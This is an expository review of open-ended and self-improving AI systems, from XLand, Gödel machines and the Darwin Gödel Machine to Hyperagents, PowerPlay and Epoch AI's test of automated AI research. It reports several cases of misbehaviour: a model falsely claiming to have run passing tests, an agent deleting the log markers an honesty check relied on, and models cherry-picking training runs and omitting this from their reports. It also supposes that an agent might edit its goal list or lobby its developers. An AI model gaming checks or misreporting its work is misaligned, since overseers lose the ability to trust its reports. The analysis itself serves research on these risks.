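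Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments, and their demonstrations use small grids. But the agent with the key sought an ability before it had a task that required it.

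## What happens when the supply of goals is limited

A reward for learning progress dries up when an agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent starts with competence C₀(g) on each goal g, and could in principle reach each goal every time. Because signed progress on a goal adds up to the final competence minus the initial competence, the agent can never earn more than

Σ (1 − C₀(g))

where the sum runs over all its goals. With N goals and the same starting competence c on each, this comes to N(1 − c). An agent with ten goals that it reaches 20% of the time can earn at most 8, whether it takes a day or a century. Impossible goals add nothing to the total. The cap does not hold for absolute progress, since an agent can earn more of that by forgetting and relearning.

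### How generalisation uses up goals

A learner runs out of goals sooner if the goals resemble one another. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for each of 100 points it learns to touch, and needs 200 attempts to master one. If practice at one point didn't help with the others, the arm would need 20,000 attempts to earn the full reward of 100. If the points lay in ten clusters of ten, and mastering one point in a cluster let the arm touch the other nine, it would need only 2,000. It would still earn 100, but only 10 of that would come from points it had practised. Forestier and colleagues' robots benefited from a similar effect, because an attempt at one goal produced data that helped with others.

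Generalisation also limits the reward an agent can earn by splitting one skill into many goals. An arm that can touch one point on a table can almost certainly touch the point a millimetre to its left. Its competence there is already close to 1, so practising the second point earns almost no reward for learning progress. Although a table has infinitely many points, the arm can make nearly all the possible progress on them in a finite amount of practice.

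### XLand and its successor

DeepMind tried to build a supply of tasks that no agent could exhaust. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world. Each task combined a landscape, a set of other players, and a goal for every player. The goals were logical combinations of about 200 simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". These combinations allowed more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and a landscape of nine by nine tiles could take more than 10¹⁶ forms. An agent earned 1 point for every step on which it met its goal, up to 900 per episode.

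At any moment, most of these tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The system therefore tested each candidate task by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that moved at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random player, and the random player scored poorly. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds for these tests. When one agent outperformed another on every measure, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

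The filter compared the agent with a random player, so it did not measure progress. Stooke and colleagues note that they could instead have compared the agent with its past self, which would have shown whether it had recently improved at the task. The agents' reward did not depend on progress either. For the first two of five generations, an agent earned reward for meeting its goal, then for undoing what it had done, then for meeting the goal again. This taught it to change its surroundings. Later generations earned the ordinary reward.

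The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks it had not trained on. It earned some reward on 95% of them, including every task a person could solve. A single rewarded step was enough to count, so this was a weak test. But the agent's median score was also 112% of the estimated best possible score. That estimate came from previously trained agents and was evidently too low. In a separate comparison, removing the filter cut the score at the 10th percentile of tasks by about 65%.

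In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) enlarged XLand to more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks by adding rules about how objects change. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. The agent, AdA, often could not see the rules and had to find them by experiment. During training, it had up to six attempts at each task and could remember its earlier attempts. The team tried two ways of choosing tasks, and both worked much better than random choice. One compared AdA with a player that did nothing, and the other kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret.

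AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, and it improved about as quickly as human players on 30 tasks written by people. However, it stopped improving after 13 attempts. The number of tasks had not caused this plateau, because AdA kept improving for more than half an hour when the team allowed up to 24 attempts per task in training and lengthened its memory.

Agents that drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents that drew on 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, and each attempt took at least 75 steps, so it made at most about 1.3 billion attempts, far too few to exhaust the larger pool. The larger pool probably helped because it was more varied.

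XLand's variety still had limits. The team found that simple environments could hold back the gains from larger networks. AdA also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, despite its 10⁴⁰ tasks.

### Goals in words and worlds made to order

Gaven and colleagues drew the 25,000 goals in their text world of plants and animals from about 20 million combinations of instruction and scene. Their method, MAGELLAN, chooses all goals at random at first, and later does so about 20% of the time. Otherwise, it favours goals for which its prediction of the agent's success has changed most.

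Gaven and colleagues compared the predictions with the agent's actual success rate on goals outside the training set:

| Kind of goal | Number in the 25,000 | Average error, MAGELLAN | Average error, separate record for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 20,000 | – | – |
| Pick something up | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 800 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Grow a herbivore | 175 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
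| Grow a carnivore | 25 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

An agent that starts with no skill can earn a total reward of at most 5,000 from this list. Most of that is for picking things up, and only 25 is for growing carnivores, the hardest skill.

The last column shows how inaccurate competence estimates could let the total reward exceed the cap. A method that keeps a separate record for each goal assumes a competence of 0 on any goal the agent has not tried. The agents could already pick up almost anything, so that estimate was off by 0.98. The estimate for carnivores was right only because the agents trained with this method never learned to grow one. Gaven and colleagues used these estimates only to choose goals. If a designer used them as a reward, an agent could earn nearly 1 for each new object it picked up without learning anything, and adding trivial goals would raise the total.

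Progress can also stop while much remains to be learned. At several points in one training run, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals with new ones. At one point, the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants, and was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN had no learning progress to guide its choice of goals, so the agent had to find its next skill by trying goals at random. At a later point, the agent was already improving at growing carnivores, and MAGELLAN directed it to the new carnivore goals.

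Another approach is to have a model generate the goals. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. It is a version of Google's Gemini model, trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing. In an unfamiliar game, one model sets it tasks and another scores its attempts, and the agent learns from the scored experience. It can also practise in new worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates from a description or an image. The team reports that the agent learned new skills this way without further human demonstrations. As in XLand, the agent is rewarded for doing the tasks, but the supply of tasks now depends on what the task-setting model can generate and what the scoring model can assess.

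### What makes learning open-ended

Researchers often describe such systems as "open-ended", but they rarely define the term. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a process is open-ended if some observer would judge that it keeps producing new things from time to time, forever. These may be goals, observations, skills or reward functions. An agent that pursues goals fits the definition if it can keep learning new skills.

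No finite goal space can meet this requirement, because the agent would eventually run out of new goals. DeepMind's version of XLand had at most three players and a fixed set of relations, so the number of possible games was astronomically large but finite. An infinite goal space may also fail, depending on what the observer counts as new. If an agent keeps touching a table at different points, every point is new to someone who compares coordinates, but someone who sees touching the table as one skill would find nothing new in the thousandth point. The definition also doesn't specify how often new things must appear, or whether they must be harder or more useful than the old ones. Sigaud and colleagues offer it as a starting point and acknowledge that many researchers have something richer in mind.

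Belikov warns that an agent can exhaust a fixed intrinsic reward even when its surroundings allow endless variety. For example, an agent rewarded for making varied and orderly images might find a limited set of them and cycle through it indefinitely. Belikov suggests that open-ended learning needs a growing supply of challenges, which could come from rivals that evolve alongside the agent, newly generated environments, or rewards that change as old behaviours become common.

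### A short list of goals as a safety measure

If a growing supply of goals sustains an agent's drive to improve, a developer might try to contain that drive by giving the agent a short, fixed list of goals. An agent rewarded only for signed progress on 50 goals can never earn a total reward of more than 50. People can also read all 50 goals and remove any that look dangerous.

However, the cap limits only the reward, not the abilities the agent acquires to earn it. One of the 50 goals might be to prove a difficult theorem, which would earn at most 1 but require more ability than the other 49 combined. An agent that succeeds at a goal 99% of the time can still gain another 0.01. If it plans ahead and values only this reward, it has reason to put enormous effort into earning that 0.01, including by making itself more capable. A developer could weaken this incentive by counting 95% as full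 mastery and reducing the reward as the agent uses more computing time.

The agent may also use what it learns for things that are not on the list. In one XLand test, the agent had to reach an object on a raised floor with no ramp. The training worlds never included an unreachable floor. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing may have been only a habit the agent fell back on when stuck, but the agent did use the result.

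The agent could learn other skills with little extra training. In another test, a second player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent could not do this at first but learned to after 30 minutes of further training. Across a set of such tasks, the same amount of training raised its reward from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent that started from scratch reached only 9%.

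The XLand agent's failures are more encouraging for a developer who wants to limit what an agent can do. The XLand agent fell into a chasm and got stuck, probably because the training worlds had no places it couldn't escape from, and it could not build several ramps to climb several floors. These failures and AdA's trouble with tools suggest that leaving some kinds of situation out of training can limit an agent's abilities more effectively than shortening its list of goals. But these agents learned only from their simulated worlds, whereas SIMA 2 starts with Gemini's knowledge and reasoning and would keep much of both even if developers gave it only 50 tasks in one game.

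A fixed list of goals also has to be protected from changes, because an agent that seeks reward for progress would have a reason to edit the list if it could, or to persuade its developers to lengthen it.

### When goals can be any program

At the other extreme, a developer could let an agent choose any goal that can be written as a program. Gaven and colleagues consider code a promising goal space because language models are good at writing it. There are infinitely many possible programs, but an agent's learning still has limits.

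Computing time limits how many goals an agent can try. Sigaud and colleagues similarly say that people master some tasks and not others because their lives are too short to learn everything. Memory limits how many skills an agent can keep. Once its memory is full, it could keep learning forever and earn no signed progress overall, because it would lose an old skill for each new one.

The environment limits what the agent can practise. A program that runs in isolation can teach an agent about programming but gives it no practice at catching a ball. Scarce resources can also make some kinds of practice unsustainable. Belikov proposes an experiment in which every action uses energy, and an agent that runs low moves weakly and erratically. The agent could not play with the same toy forever, because it would have to find food.

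A goal can earn reward only if a verifier, the part of the system that evaluates results, can check whether the agent has reached it. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, so a verifier for code needs a time limit, and goals that take longer to check earn no reward. But if a verifier wrongly accepted a certain kind of answer, an agent that could invent its own goals could keep inventing ones that exploit the mistake, and earn unlimited reward for skills it does not have.

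## The Gödel machine and coding agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can write programs could also rewrite the program that runs it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a machine that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The design remains theoretical because such proofs are impractical for real systems. More recent coding agents do rewrite themselves, but they test each change instead of proving that it is worthwhile.

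### Proving that a rewrite is worthwhile

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and may do so badly. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to all of the software, including itself.

The designer gives the machine a utility function, a formula for what it should maximise. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

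u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The machine also needs axioms, statements its proofs take for granted. They cover how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources computing and acting use, how the world may respond, and how to calculate utility. They also describe the machine's own initial software, which is possible without circularity because a program can print its own code.

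The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which can propose replacement software and try to write a proof about it. These programs can add only axioms, observations of the machine's memory, and statements that follow by the rules of logic, so they cannot slip a false step into a proof. The searcher wants a proof that ends with a statement of this form:

u(switch to the replacement at time t₁) > u(keep running the current software)

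When it finds one, the machine checks that there is still time to switch at t₁, then runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Running the current software includes continuing the search, so the comparison accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left, earns 1 per hour, and finds a rewrite that would raise this to 1.5 but delete the proof searcher. Suppose its axioms also imply that ten more hours of searching would find a rewrite that earns 2 per hour. Switching now is worth 150 and continuing is worth 10 + 180 = 190, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch. More generally, Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that, as long as the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

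The theorem also covers what happens after the switch, because the value of a replacement depends on everything it will do, including how it will change itself. The machine therefore doesn't have to prove separately that its new way of improving itself is good.

This guarantee of optimality is limited, because it compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would find and relies on axioms that may be wrong about the world. The machine must also pass up improvements that it cannot prove worthwhile. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber notes that in some artificial environments the machine would never prove any rewrite worthwhile. Other proofs should be easy, however. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to show that the time saved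 over a long life exceeds the time the change takes, without calculating either utility exactly.

Finding even an easy proof could take far too long. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a smaller share of its time the longer the program is. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰, so the search can take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could speed up its searcher by rewriting it, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

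### A machine that might make itself stupid

The Gödel machine gets no reward for getting better, so it improves its abilities only if it can prove that this will increase its total reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life finds such a proof and spends ten years building faster hardware. In another, the machine earns the most by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. It has no use for greater ability, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

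The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. If the axioms are accurate, such a proof would answer Salib's objection that an improved system may end up with different goals.

A Gödel machine would never master a useless skill if doing so took time or memory that it could use to earn reward. It also wouldn't learn a useless skill that took neither, because it must prove that a rewrite will increase its utility before making it. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, which makes any rewrite that it can prove will not lower its utility. This version might pick up useless skills and make other pointless changes, though it would not seek them out.

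The Gödel machine accepts any utility function that can be written formally, so its designer could make improvement an end in itself by using learning progress as the reward. The machine would then look for rewrites that increase its lifetime progress. If the formula used absolute progress, the machine might rewrite itself to keep forgetting and relearning the same skill.

### An archive of agents

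*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with experiment, because nobody can prove that a change to a system built on a language model will help. For example, a tool for running tests may help one model and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then measures the result on programming problems.

The agents in this system are Python programs built around a language model. The model's weights never change, but an agent can edit its own code, including its tools, its instructions to the model, and the steps it follows. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a whole file but could not edit individual lines.

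In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being chosen is roughly proportional to its benchmark score and inversely proportional to its number of working children. An agent that scores 40% and has four children is about half as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20% and has one child. The system then proposes a new feature based on the parent's benchmark record, and the parent adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

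The team ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit individual lines, make several attempts at a problem, and use a second model to pick the best attempt. How the agents carried out an idea mattered a great deal. Two agents tried to make editing more precise, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

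Both the archive and the self-modification contributed to the gains. When the first agent made all the changes to its successors' code, scores rose early and then levelled off. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder to find. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

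### What the benchmarks did not select for

Selecting agents by benchmark score rewards their level of skill, not their progress. Two agents that score 50% and have the same number of children are equally likely to become parents, even if one scored 20 points above its own parent and the other scored 5 points below. Scores also depend partly on luck, and an agent may do well only on the tasks used for selection. The best agent scored 24 points higher than the first agent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 16.5 points higher, about a third less, on the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks.

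Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the best agents on the benchmark that had played no part in its selection:

| Benchmark used for selection | Benchmark used for the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent selected on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent selected on Polyglot, but the latter gained much less on SWE-bench, perhaps because most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file, while SWE-bench tasks may involve changes to several. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during selection, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the first agent 19.0%.

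These agents gained ability beyond the tasks used to select them, but the tests cover only programming. Much of the gain came from using an existing model better. An agent that can replace one line instead of a whole file makes fewer mistakes on almost any programming task, including those outside the benchmark.

### The agent that removed the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected agents for honesty about their tool use. When the language model had a very long input, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all of them had passed, although it had not run anything. To catch this, the team's software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

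Each agent attempted three programming tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with up to 1 point for avoiding false reports and up to 1 for using tools every time it called the model. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress by improving the records of tool use and removing false reports from the text, and its best agent scored 1.67.

Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the model could still make false reports.

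It is unclear whether the agent did this to pass the check. The team had hidden the checking code, and the comments in the agent's new code describe the change as a move to a more structured log. The agent might have removed the markers while tidying up. The selection process would have favoured the change either way, because it used only the score. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code, which suggests that some of them used what they knew about the check.

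### Editing the procedure for improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that proposed new features, which its designers had written for programming tasks. It also relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at editing its own code. This assumption holds for programming but not for most other work. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, probably will not make an agent better at editing its code.

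Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does work such as grading an exam, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The system still keeps an archive and tests each new version. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or calculated scores. The team kept these parts fixed for stability and safety. The agent that removed its markers shows what can happen when an agent can edit something its score depends on.

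On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the earlier system, without any features designed for programming. The team then ran them on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the typical best agent predicted 71% of the acceptance decisions correctly, compared with 0% for the first agent.

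That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The first agent scored 0% because it did not give its answers in the required format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also typically ended at 0%, but a version that people adapted to the task reached 59%. Hyperagents scored higher than the adapted version on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant, so their main advantage was that people did not have to adapt them.

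The robot task tested the agents on a goal they had not practised. During selection, they wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The adapted version often produced robots that stood tall, while the hyperagents almost always produced robots that jumped.

### Carrying the improver to mathematics grading

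To find out whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They measured the results with

improvement@k = score of the best new task agent − score of the starting task agent

where the meta agent may produce up to k new task agents. The researchers pick the best one on a separate set of problems, so that luck on the final test does not affect the choice. The meta agent cannot change itself during this test, so the measure reflects only how well it can already improve something else.

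They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, and chose it for how much its descendants had improved. Each then had 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The score is the share of solutions that received the same grade as an expert had given:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | First hyperagent | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
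| First hyperagent | Earlier runs | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Earlier runs | First hyperagent | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Earlier runs | Earlier runs | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | Adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent's skill at improving agents, which carried over to grading. The task agents had learned little that helped there. The agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had become good at their own tasks but could not produce a better grader, presumably because people had supplied the knowledge of how to improve at those tasks.

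As with paper review, every starting grader scored about 0 because its answers were unusable. A grader that wrote any valid grade would be right some of the time, so the meta agents that stayed at 0 probably never fixed even the format. Part of the 0.63 therefore comes from fixing the format, which is quite simple.

The advantage looked even smaller in a longer experiment. When the hyperagents could also modify their meta agents for 200 rounds, those from earlier runs reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience helped hyperagents improve faster, but it may not have raised the level they eventually reached.

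The meta agents had given themselves a memory, where they recorded which versions had worked, why others had failed, and what to try next. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that its latest version was accepting far too many papers and planned a stricter one. Another had written a program that took its average score over the last five versions and subtracted the average over the five before. This is almost the same measure of learning progress that guided the robots described earlier, but here the agent used it to help decide what to change next, without being asked to and without being rewarded for it.

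### From better tools to better training

These agents improve the software around a language model, so the model limits what they can do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems could rewrite the model's training program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of that harder skill by the research group Epoch AI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper.

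Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still did not fully match its results, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average. In their reasoning, both models recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described some runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A self-improving system that relied on such reports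 could keep accepting useless changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs its own tests, but choosing the best of many noisy scores creates the same bias.

Models do much better when they can use known methods. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major advances, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to test, on which agents are making progress, from open-ended research, where they still fall short.

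Epoch AI's test covered one invention, and its result may not hold for long. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Where the drive comes from

A Gödel machine looks for ways to improve because its own software includes a proof searcher, and it stops if its utility function favors stopping. With the coding agents, an outer program selects an agent, tells it to modify its code, tests the result and selects the next parent, so the agent never chooses between improving itself and doing something else. A high score also doesn't change the language model's weights, so it cannot reinforce a tendency to seek self-improvement in them.

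The score does affect which code survives. An agent that edits code well tends to have children with high scores, and those children are more likely to become parents. Their code can then spread through the archive, along with any habits that help with later improvements. Similarly, when Krueger and colleagues repeatedly copied the best of several programs, the programs came to make larger errors early on in exchange for smaller ones later. A hyperagent that spends a round building a memory may also gain nothing at first, but its descendants can use the memory to improve faster.

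Selecting agents by their own scores favours such investments only indirectly. Suppose one agent scores 50% and its children score 48%, while another scores 30% and its children score 45%. The second agent is better at producing improvements, despite its lower score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It guides its search by how productive a whole clade is, meaning an agent and its descendants. This comes much closer to selecting agents for the ability to improve, though the outer program still controls when they improve.

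The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. The agent improves its tools to solve that problem, just as Omohundro's chess robot would adopt a faster search algorithm to win at chess.

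## PowerPlay, a system built to enlarge what it can solve

PowerPlay needs no outside goal, unlike a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself to earn more of whatever its designer chose, or the coding agents, which are kept if they score well on a benchmark. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a way to train an increasingly general problem solver by having it invent its own problems, much as babies play with their eyes and fingers before they have any use for the skills. The system's only aim is to be able to solve more problems, though Schmidhuber hoped that the skills would later help with problems set by people.

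PowerPlay searches for tasks that a network cannot yet solve but could easily learn, rather than relying on people to supply them. Human teachers generally don't know which tasks these are, as Schmidhuber notes in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012).

### One round of the loop

The system has a solver, which can be a computer program or a neural network, and a list of the tasks that the solver has learned. Each task has a label the solver can read and a fixed procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded. An outer search algorithm generates small programs, and each of them has to invent a task, modify a copy of the solver, and demonstrate that the modification is worth keeping. If sᵢ₋₁ is the old solver, sᵢ the modified one and Tᵢ the new task, the program must show that

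sᵢ₋₁ fails Tᵢ, and sᵢ solves all of T₁, T₂, …, Tᵢ

If it succeeds, the system adopts the new solver, adds the task to the list permanently and starts the next round. If not, the system discards the changes and tries another program. Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together can be much quicker than searching for a solver alone, because the system can pick a task that is easy to solve.

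An invented example shows how four rounds might go. The solver reads a word and writes a word, and at first it writes nothing.

| Round | New task | What the old solver does | Change to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given "a", write "a" | Writes nothing | Copy the word |
| 2 | Given "ab", write "ba" | Writes "ab" | Write the word backwards |
| 3 | Given "ab", write "ba" within 8 steps | Takes 12 steps | Remove a redundant instruction |
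| 4 | Given "abc", write "abc" | Writes "cba" | Copy three-letter words, reverse the rest |

After the first round the solver can copy any word, so the system could not choose "given b, write b" as its second task. In round 2, the modified solver must still pass the first task, and it does because "a" reversed is "a". The extra instruction in round 4 is acceptable only if the solver still reverses "ab" within 8 steps.

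The solver could already copy "abc" after round 1 but lost this ability in round 2. The system accepted the loss because copying "abc" was not on the list. Schmidhuber writes that PowerPlay cannot forget a skill it has learned, but this guarantee covers only the tasks on the list. The test for novelty checks only whether the previous solver could do the task, so an ability that disappeared unnoticed can count as new when it comes back. This can happen only once per task, because the task is then on the list and protected from then on.

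### Why a faster solution is a new task

In round 3, the solver learned to do a task faster that it could already do. PowerPlay allows this because a task can include limits on running time and solver size. If the solver needs t steps for a task, the same task with a limit below t − ε is one it cannot yet solve. The designer sets the margin ε to prevent an endless series of tiny improvements.

The system can therefore make progress in two opposing ways. It can simplify its solver, which tends to help the solver generalise to tasks it has never tried. It can also invent a new task, which requires finding one where that generalisation fails. No rule divides effort between the two, because the system accepts whichever improvement it finds and checks first.

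The order of the search determines what PowerPlay finds first. In the version that Schmidhuber describes in most detail, longer programs get less time, as in the Gödel machine's proof search. A program of L bits might get a share of 2⁻ᴸ of a total allowance, which doubles whenever every program has failed. Suppose two programs would succeed if given enough time. One is 10 bits long and needs 50 steps for its three jobs, and the other is 12 bits long and needs 5 steps. With an allowance of 16,384 steps, the shorter program gets 16 steps and the longer one gets 4, so both run out of time. With 32,768, they get 32 and 8, and the longer program finishes in time. The "simplest" task is thus the one with the best combination of a short description and a short running time, which includes the time spent checking the old tasks.

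That checking could become very slow as the list grows, so the system can record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that depend on a part it has changed. Changes that affect few old skills are then quicker to check, so the search tends to find them first. In a changing environment, where the system cannot repeat an old task under the same conditions, it replays the inputs it recorded and checks that the solver still responds with the same actions.

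### Trading old skills for new ones

Schmidhuber (2013), in *PowerPlay*, the journal version of the paper, also describes softer rules. One lets some old skills become slower, provided the total running time over all of them does not increase. Another accepts a small probability of forgetting. The most general puts a cost on the solver's performance across the whole list:

Cost(s) = L(s) + α Σ [ t(T) − r(T) ]

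Here L(s) is the length of the solver, t(T) is the time it takes on task T, and r(T) is the reward for solving T. The constant α sets how much time matters compared with length. If the solver fails a task, t(T) takes a fixed maximum value. The reward for a new task should exceed this maximum, so that solving the task always lowers the cost. The system accepts a modification if

Cost(old solver) − Cost(new solver) > ε

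with both costs calculated on a list that includes the new task.

This rule allows the solver to lose a skill. Suppose α is 1, the maximum time is 100, and the reward is 120, counted only for solved tasks. If the solver takes 80 steps on an old task and fails a new one, the old task contributes 80 − 120 = −40 to the cost and the new one contributes 100, for a total of 60. A solver of the same length that fails the old task but does the new one in 10 steps has a cost of 100 − 110 = −10. Because this is lower, the system accepts the change, even though the lost skill may have been harder to learn and more useful than the faster one that replaced it.

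Users can protect a skill by themselves setting a task that requires it and giving that task a large reward. The rule also accepts the loss of a skill only if something else improves by more, so the solver could not simply alternate between forgetting and relearning a skill, as an agent rewarded for absolute progress could.

### Looking at a photograph in 67 ways

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, tried the idea on two small neural networks. The first network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. In each round, the system either picked a point and required the opposite of the network's current label, or shrank the network's weights without changing any label it had learned. At first a straight line separated the zeros from the ones, but after a few tasks it began to bend because a straight line could no longer fit the new exceptions.

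The second network moved a window of 81 by 81 pixels over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Its input was sharp at the centre of the window and coarse at the edges, and it could move the window up, down, left or right in steps of 1 to 81 pixels. One neuron ended the run when its activity rose high enough. For each new task, the system generated a set of input numbers. If the network failed to halt on them in the time allowed, the system changed a few weights at random until the network halted. The activity of three internal neurons at that moment became the task's goal, and the network had to reproduce that activity from then on.

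In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system completed 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills and the other 273 simplified the network. Srivastava and colleagues report similar results in many other runs. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. Learning a new skill changed only 2.9 connections on average, although the system could change up to 15, so new skills mostly reused existing connections. Old skills also came to need fewer connections and fewer interactions with the photograph.

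New skills may have become harder to find over time. They made up 50 of the first 227 tasks (22%) and 17 of the last 113 (15%), but this was a single run and the difference may be due to chance.

It is unclear what the 67 skills were useful for. Each consisted of moving the window about and stopping in a certain internal state. Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks, such as finding a particular building, and left for later work whether a system that had played for a while would learn people's tasks faster. The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep adding tasks to its own list without losing the earlier ones, but not that it became a more general problem solver in any sense a user would care about.

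### Easy tasks, full memories and unhelpful skills

PowerPlay is greedy, meaning it takes the quickest improvement available and does not plan ahead. Schmidhuber concedes that a supply of easy tasks could keep it from learning hard ones, at least for a time. It could even give each trivial task its own unused part of the solver, where the new skill would not interfere with other skills and would need almost no checking.

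Schmidhuber expects this to end when the solver's memory fills up, and often earlier. The system then has to use the same code for several tasks, and the resulting solver generalises to many others, so the easy new tasks run out. It also becomes harder to add a task without damaging an old skill. Schmidhuber compares this to people, who find it harder to learn truly new behaviour after the rapid exploration of infancy.

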